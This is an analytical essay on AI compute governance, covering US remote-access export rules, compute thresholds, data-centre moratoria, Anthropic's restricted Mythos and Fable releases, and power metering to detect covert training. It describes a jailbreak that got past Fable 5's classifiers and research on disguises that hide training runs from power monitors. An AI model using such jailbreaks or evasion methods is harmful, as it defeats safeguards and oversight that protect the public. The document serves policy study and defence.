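Checks on cloud customers need a law that specifies whom to refuse. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that providing cloud computing is not an export, because the customer receives a service and the chip does not move. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences for it and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition covers both deliberate and negligent access.

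The bill would let BIS regulate rentals but would not itself ban any, so nothing would change for Chinese customers until BIS wrote a rule. It went to the Senate's banking committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and was still pending in mid-November. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again. They also disagree about its scope. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supports the idea in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

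BIS acted without waiting for the bill, using the power it already has over chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the limit for "significant" compute as a combined processing-performance score of 12 million. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equated a score of 790 million with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the new limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

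That is small for a data centre but not for a developer. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, which 760 chips would supply in about five months, though a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take them more than ten years. The limit applies separately to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that an operator has linked to work as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for serving customers. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them abroad.

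The rule also seems to leave out Chinese customers of data centres on American soil, because a chip that an American company buys and installs in the United States is never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would cover them. Data centres abroad that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should be much less effective against an operator that has all the chips it wants than against one that needs next year's chips.

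A week before the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese firms were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad ahead of it. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out that the report relied on three unnamed people. By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. This suggests the rule changed behaviour quickly, though a delayed contract may go ahead once the provider has a licence.

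Nvidia had already required its cloud partners abroad to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). If the quota applies to capacity, a partner with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, more than 60 times what the government's rule allows without a licence. A loose quota is unsurprising, since Nvidia earns money from every chip its partners install.

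### Compute thresholds for training runs

A government can also regulate the training run, regardless of where the chips are or who owns them. The usual method is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers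 just as capable.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and counts all rounds of training. Developers of these models that earn more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The cluster of 20,000 H100s described earlier would reach the European threshold in about two weeks but would need ten times as long to reach the Californian one.

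The two thresholds separate developers whose models deserve a closer look from those that regulators can leave alone, and neither forbids anything. A harmless developer flagged by mistake has to do some paperwork, but it would have to give up its model if the same threshold were a ban.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Suppose this efficiency improves by a factor *a* every year. If a capability needs C<sub>0</sub> FLOP today, then after *t* years it needs

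C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> / a<sup>t</sup>

and the requirement falls to a tenth after ln 10 / ln *a* years. With *a* = 3, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>25</sup> in about 2.1 years. A developer could then build it without coming near California's threshold.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most widely used estimate of *a*. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, based on models released between 2012 and 2023. That makes *a* about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that *a* had risen to about 4. AI systems now do part of the research. If they doubled its pace, two years of gains at *a* = 3 would arrive in one year, and *a* would be 9.

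| Yearly gain in efficiency (*a*) | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to fall to 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 3.9 years |
| 2.8 (their central estimate) | 2.2 years |
| 4 (Amodei's guess) | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 (fast end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 1.4 years |
| 9 (*a* = 3 at double the pace) | 1.0 year |

One value of *a* probably does not fit models of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) reran experiments on the main inventions of this period and found that most of the gain came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models was much slower. If that still holds, a threshold near the frontier goes out of date faster than one far below it.

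The obvious remedy is to change the threshold, which the Commission has the power to do, but a legislature must decide which danger it is worried about before it can say whether the threshold should rise or fall. To keep catching the same capability, a regulator must divide the threshold by three every year, which lowers 10<sup>26</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> after five years. To keep catching only the largest models, it must raise the threshold as those models grow. At the historical rate of one doubling every six months, that means multiplying the threshold by four every year, which raises 10<sup>26</sup> to about 10<sup>29</sup> after five years. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 250,000.

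Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the best argument for continuing to watch the largest developers. Better efficiency lets more people reach a given capability, but it also lets developers with huge clusters do more with them. Suppose two developers can train with 10<sup>27</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If efficiency improves tenfold, their runs will be equivalent to 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, and the first developer will still have 100 times as much effective compute. New dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at the largest developers. Watching those developers gives regulators a warning and society some time to prepare before the same capabilities become cheap.

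The weak point of these limits is how much warning time they provide. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. It lists distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, among the key reasons for the small gap. Because followers can copy from the leader in this way, the warning period is shorter than efficiency gains alone would make it.

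### Compute that thresholds miss

Distillation is also a problem for the threshold, because the smaller model may take very little compute to train and still have much of the ability of a larger model that somebody else paid to develop.

Developers can also use compute after training, when the model answers. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning, or tries a problem 100 times and keeps the best attempt, does better than one that answers at once. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that a developer can cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. At that rate, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, and a training threshold would not count the extra compute used to answer.

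Using more computing to run a model, in place of more training, is expensive for anyone with many users because every answer costs more. It is more attractive to someone who wants a few very good answers, such as a way into a particular bank's network. Limits on training runs miss this use, but limits on rented chips cover some of it, since they apply to running a model as well as training it.

### Caps and bans

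Some people want a threshold that developers may not cross. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, proposed an international agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and put runs above 10<sup>22</sup> under supervision. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and developers have already trained many models with more compute. The proposal would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. This restriction is severe, but it follows from the formula. With *a* = 3, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could achieve in four years what takes about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. Enforcing a ban would also require a way to detect undeclared runs.

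The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

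The objection is to the precursor traits, and it shows the drawback of dropping compute as the test. Traits are more closely tied to the danger than FLOP are, and they do not go out of date when efficiency improves. But a developer can count FLOP in advance, whereas people can argue for years over whether a system has a trait, and a broad description may fit products already on sale. Supporters can reply that precursors must appear before superintelligence, so a list that no current system came close to meeting might take effect too late. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

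### Moratoria on new data centres

Local governments can simply refuse permission to build data centres. In January 2026 the city councils of Madison, Wisconsin, and New Orleans each paused new data centres for a year while officials worked out rules for them. Maine's legislature went further in April, passing a pause until November 2027 on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after legislators declined to exempt a project at a former paper mill.

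Supporters of these pauses mostly give local reasons: higher electricity bills, strain on the grid, water use, noise and the loss of land. Few councils say they are protecting people from dangerous AI models. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez did give that reason in March, when they proposed a national moratorium that would last until Congress passed AI safeguards.

A one-year local pause usually stops new applications but exempts approved projects, so it can take effect without stopping any construction that year. Older and longer restrictions are better evidence of the effects. Ireland's grid operator all but stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in about 2022. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, because sites that already had contracts kept growing.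 The freeze probably prevented a larger increase.

A refusal can also lead a developer to redesign a data centre rather than abandon it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted against annexing the site of a large planned data centre called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer kept the site, outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. This gave residents who were worried about water much of what they wanted, but it did not reduce the planned computing power.

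Over a longer period, a pause on new data centres can help move construction to a neighbouring country, as Singapore's did. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for power and land, and began accepting a limited number again in 2022. During and after the pause, developers built heavily in Johor, just across the strait. Land and electricity were also cheaper there, so the pause was only one cause of the boom, but it ruled out Singapore as the nearest alternative. Johor now hosts the ByteDance and Oracle cluster that makes China's rented compute so hard to estimate.

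## Limits on who may use a finished model

Limits on chips and data centres affect who can build a model. Once the model exists, its developer can decide who uses it by keeping the parameters on its own servers and giving customers access only over the internet. Anthropic voluntarily set such a limit in 2026, and two months later the US government imposed a stricter one on the company's next models.

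### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can use to break into software). Anthropic did not release it to the public and gave access only to selected defenders, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June the company added about 150 more from over 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people.

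Everyone else, including attackers, had to use weaker models. This was meant to give defenders a head start, because a model that can find a flaw is equally useful for repairing and exploiting it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

In that time, the model has to report a suspected flaw, and a person has to reproduce it and judge how serious it is. The report then goes to the software's maintainers, who in open-source projects are often volunteers. They write a patch, but the software remains vulnerable to that flaw until users install it.

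In May, Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme, that it was withholding the model because nobody, Anthropic included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On 2 June it wrote that it had still not developed such safeguards. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public.

Fable 5 had new safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. The same underlying model with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Testers from the US and British governments had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic itself had set the condition for ending its limit and decided when it had met that condition. An administration official told the news site Axios that US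 officials had asked Anthropic to hold the new models back and that it had refused.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence, effective immediately, to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

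The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable 5 and written a report on it. The official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company argued that if that were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

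The company later tested the claim behind its objection. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of these vulnerabilities, and all eight other models the company tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also found that the capabilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

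The government had a better argument for a delay than the Amazon report. Anthropic had written that someone would probably one day find a universal jailbreak that would unlock most of the model's hacking abilities at once. An official who believed this and knew that government networks were full of unpatched software could reasonably want a delay before hundreds of millions of people had access. The value of the delay depends on how much the agencies fixed in less than three weeks.

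Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On the same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

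In return, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models for testing and to warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks. The order therefore changed what Anthropic does, but it is doubtful that blocking this jailbreak made anyone safer, because a hacker stopped by the new classifier can get the same help from the other models.

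| | Project Glasswing | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | US Commerce Department |
| Who had no access | Everyone outside the chosen organisations | On paper, foreign nationals; in practice, all customers until 26 June |
| What would end it | Safeguards that Anthropic considered strong enough | The commerce secretary's approval |
| Cost of breaking it | None in law | Legal penalties |

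### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters, usually about specific Chinese customers. It had never before sent one that covered all foreigners.

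Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for a worldwide rule. For example, one customer that sued over the order, Legion LegalTech, makes software for lawyers and has staff in Canada.

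More fundamentally, there may have been no export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 send questions and get answers without ever receiving the model. BIS had treated remote use of software as outside its export rules since 2009, and the June order relied on a power that the pending Remote Access Security Act is meant to create.

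Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that access might amount to handing over a model's technology bit by bit, because foreign developers can distil the model from its answers. But the same regulations exempt ordinary compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from one to something like the original code. If that possibility does not make releasing a program an export of technology, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

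No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try the same thing again, and a company that wants to resist will have no precedent either way.

### The cost to allies

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no claim under their contracts. Some had been using them for defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and the clearance of 26 June helped only American institutions. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign Glasswing partners.

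The immediate damage was probably modest. The older models still worked, and Woodward and Rogoyski think that most successful break-ins come from basic failings such as unpatched systems. They worry that if the best models become a normal part of defending a power grid, a country that rents them from abroad could lose part of its defence in an afternoon.

Foreign customers can protect themselves against this by switching to open-weight models, which no government can withdraw. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order pushed them to do so. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone in any country could run it. Z.ai must have trained the model long before the order, but the order gave the company an excellent selling point. On OpenRouter, a service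 that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models had already grown from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, according to the same article. Price must explain much of that growth, since most of it came before June.

If the order did move some customers to open-weight models, it worked against its own purpose, because the developer of such a model cannot watch for misuse or cut off a hacker.

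### Whether defenders used the head start

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of the ledger's entries by the security company VulnCheck. On 2 November, nearly seven months into the Glasswing programme, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Its models had produced 37,966 findings altogether, most of them still unchecked.

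The figure of 217 understates how many flaws maintainers have repaired. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws on the same date, out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither count covers what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

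Even with the larger count, open-source repairs are slow. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 421 patched flaws as of early September, so maintainers patched about 208 more in the following two months, or roughly 25 a week. At that rate they would need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458, not counting new reports, while Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year.

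Some of the backlog does not need fixing. Anthropic sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, and by early October it had sent nearly 5,000. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had reviewed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and seems to enjoy writing about Glasswing, but these figures come from the ledger itself.

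Too few people can check reports and write patches, as Anthropic admitted in May, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Keeping a model from attackers doesn't relieve this shortage, but it gives the available people more time. That time is most useful to a company like Mozilla, which has paid staff to work through its own list, and least useful to a volunteer with a full inbox.

### Whether there were fewer attacks

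Glasswing was meant to prevent break-ins, which a count of patches does not directly measure. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that the year's total of software flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice that of 2025, and that VulnCheck attributed most of the rise to AI. But the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share of a much larger total implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. But a flaw enters these statistics only when somebody records it. AI tools may have revealed attacks that would have gone unnoticed in earlier years, in which case the number of actual break-ins rose by less.

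Flaws found by Anthropic have been exploited less often than average. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credited the company with discovering 442 published vulnerabilities, of which attackers had exploited two. At the general rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or the flaws may have been mostly unattractive to attackers, which is VulnCheck's interpretation. With numbers this small, chance could also explain much of the difference.

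These figures can't show whether restricting Mythos prevented attacks, because nobody knows how many there would have been if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, or to no one. Researchers could match each of the thousand or so open-source projects that Anthropic scanned with a similar project it didn't scan, then compare how often attackers broke into the two groups before and after April. But this would measure the benefit of scanning, not of restricting the model, since defenders could have scanned the same projects with a model on public sale. The effect of the restriction is harder to isolate, because a model is available either to attackers everywhere or to none of them.

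### How long a limit can hold

Limiting who may use a closed model helps only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, most likely an open-weight one. In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the strongest new candidate, Kimi K3. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July and later published its weights.

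*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | Most capable closed models |
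|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws: overall score | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Browser flaws: attacker can run any code | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Company network: average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Company network: complete attacks | Not stated | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the victim's machine, which is what attackers want most. By that measure, the limit on Mythos was still keeping a valuable ability from attackers after three months. The one complete attack on the company network is less reassuring. A well-run company would be a much harder target, because this network had no defenders watching it and the testers gave the model its first foothold. But many small organisations are not well run, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The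 testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less from those models than the table suggests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, for example, did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on simulated networks as one released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models were therefore 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

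Counting from April, that would put an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against projecting the gap forward, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and followers may need longer to repeat it. Kimi K3's results in July are consistent with that warning. Still, the head start is plausibly several months to a year.

A head start of that length is enough to patch a single serious flaw, but not to clear a queue that would take maintainers three years. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average.

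### China's draft controls

Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the length of the head start depends partly on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

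The draft is almost the reverse of the American order. AsiaOne reported that it would cover a company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which is the kind of use the American order tried to control. The Chinese approach is easier to apply, because a company knows when it ships a model to a foreign data centre but often cannot tell who is using the model online. It also does much less to prevent misuse, because foreign hackers can still use the model online.

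Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, so the draft would not apply to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said that preventing misuse was one of its aims and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. If officials approve open-weight releases as a formality, American limits on closed models will stay effective no longer than they do now. If officials refuse licences for models with strong hacking abilities, those limits could stay effective for longer, and the Chinese export control would give Western defenders more time.

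## Electricity metering as a way to detect AI training

A cap on training runs, or a legal requirement to report runs above a threshold, works only if someone can find the runs that developers do not declare. Chips need electricity to calculate, so an inspector could look for undeclared training by monitoring the power supply. Another advantage of metering the supply cable is that the readings do not pass through the operator's hardware or software.

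### From operations to megawatts

Every arithmetic operation switches transistors, which uses a little energy. The energy that a building has used therefore puts a ceiling on the work its chips have done:

operations ≤ energy used / lowest possible energy per operation

The same reasoning can be used to estimate a training run's electricity use from its size. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on H100s that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of their peak speed. The run takes 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts on average, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips, which together draw 45 megawatts.

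The figure of 1.4 kilowatts is consistent with average consumption at a real site, but not with consumption at full load. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the Memphis data centre had 100,000 H100s and 139 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2024, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip before cooling. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to a site's capacity, but average consumption is 60–80% of capacity. The average would therefore be 1.0 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip. At full load it would be 1.7 to 2.1 kilowatts, so the developer in the example would need a power connection of roughly 54 to 67 megawatts.

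Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the Texas site has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of computing equipment, or 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. On those chips, the same run would draw about 26 megawatts instead of 45 and use only 3% of the site's computing capacity.

The trend seems likely to continue. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that two buildings due in 2028 will add about 705,000 H100-equivalents with only 158 megawatts of computing equipment. At that efficiency the run would draw about 7 megawatts. A rule that flags every site above a set number of megawatts would therefore go out of date, much as a fixed compute threshold does.

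### How much hidden work a meter allows

The ceiling on total work is loose because operations differ in how much energy they need. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia's A100. Most of this difference comes from the precision of the numbers, and their values account for a further factor of nearly two. An inspector who knows only the total energy cannot tell whether it went to a few operations that each used a lot or many that each used little.

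The researchers then calculated how much undeclared work could fit alongside declared work, assuming that the inspector can confirm that the declared work ran and at what precision. The energy budget allows at most

hidden operations = (D × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) + U) / r<sub>hidden</sub>

where D is the number of declared operations, r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy each of them could have taken, U is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything else, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation could take.

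Suppose an A100 spends 30% of its capacity on declared 16-bit work, which is about 94 trillion operations per second. Each operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the inspector's estimate of the power used for this work is uncertain by about 102 watts. Uncertainty about the chip's other consumption adds 41 watts. If a hidden operation takes as little as 0.51 picojoules, the combined 143 watts could power about 280 trillion hidden operations per second, or 90% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

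In the worst case, hidden work could reach 116% of that capacity. It can exceed 100% because the chip performs less precise arithmetic faster. This limit is deliberately cautious, since there may be no real program that can reach every extreme at once. In a test on real chips, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the capacity without using more total energy than honest work could have used.

The researchers could lower the limit to 0.059 if the inspector knew the chip's clock speed and how it uses its memory, and reran the declared work on trusted hardware. The chip would also have to be in continuous use, and the hidden work would have to resemble one of two real AI computations that the researchers measured. Nobody yet has a practical way to establish the clock speed without trusting the operator.

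Even 5.9% is a lot at a large site. At Abilene it would be about 60,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the example run in roughly seven weeks. This figure is only illustrative, because the researchers measured individual chips and give no limit for a whole building. But total energy is clearly more useful for ruling out a large run at a small site than for finding one inside a large site. Epoch AI found that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so this problem is growing.

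### The rhythm of a training run

Second-to-second changes in power use reveal more about the kind of work the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second. Their power draw drops by around 30% during each exchange, and because they pause in step, the whole building's consumption pulses. Chips that answer users' questions start and finish at different times, so their power use normally has no common rhythm.

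*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this pulse. The detector divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping stretches and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. A strong frequency that persists from one stretch to the next suggests training.

The rhythm can drift, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one and overheated chips slow down. The detector therefore follows the frequency as it moves, using a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It looks for the path with the highest score

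V = (1/N) × [sum of L(k<sub>j</sub>, j) − sum of |k<sub>j</sub> − k<sub>j−1</sub>|]

where N is the number of stretches, k<sub>j</sub> is the numbered frequency band that the path occupies in stretch j, and L is the logarithm of that band's strength relative to the median band. The second sum is a penalty for jumping between bands, which stops the detector from stringing together random peaks. If V exceeds a threshold, the detector reports training. The researchers chose a threshold that only 1% of simulated five-minute recordings would exceed when the building's main work was answering questions.

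In the simulations, the detector found every undisguised run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% when it drifted most. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Most smart meters at American businesses record every 15 minutes or hour, which is far too slow.

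The researchers also simulated eight ways operators might try to hide their training. The detector still caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings tested. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. The researchers caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise when they combined a whole day of recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the remaining runs, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time.

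This disguise makes the training less effective, though it does not slow the chips down. In a small experiment on a real chip, the operator needed 93% more compute to get an equally good model, or 81% more after careful tuning. A second version of the disguise needed 267% more and was also easier to catch, since the detector found every such run within six hours. With 93% more compute, the example run would use about 188 gigawatt-hours of electricity instead of 97. That would deter a company with a limited budget, but a government that badly wanted the model might pay. The experiment used a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

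The main weakness of this evidence is that all the power readings are simulated. The researchers took the simulation of training from earlier work that drew on published measurements, but they had to write the simulation of ordinary use themselves and have not checked it against real data, which owners of large data centres keep private. A test with a real meter outside a cluster of many chips is planned.

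The detector responds to any regular rhythm in power draw, whatever the cause. A data centre that processes questions in large batches may produce a similar rhythm, and so may a chip's power controls. Small training runs and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) would also set off the detector, even if the rules allow them. Operators may install equipment that smooths a building's power draw to protect the grid. This could erase the signal unless the inspector puts the meter between that equipment and the chips.

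### Tests on real chips

Experiments on individual chips have produced better results than the simulations, but under easier conditions. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The method records the chip doing approved work, then raises an alarm when the current looks different from those recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among approved work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

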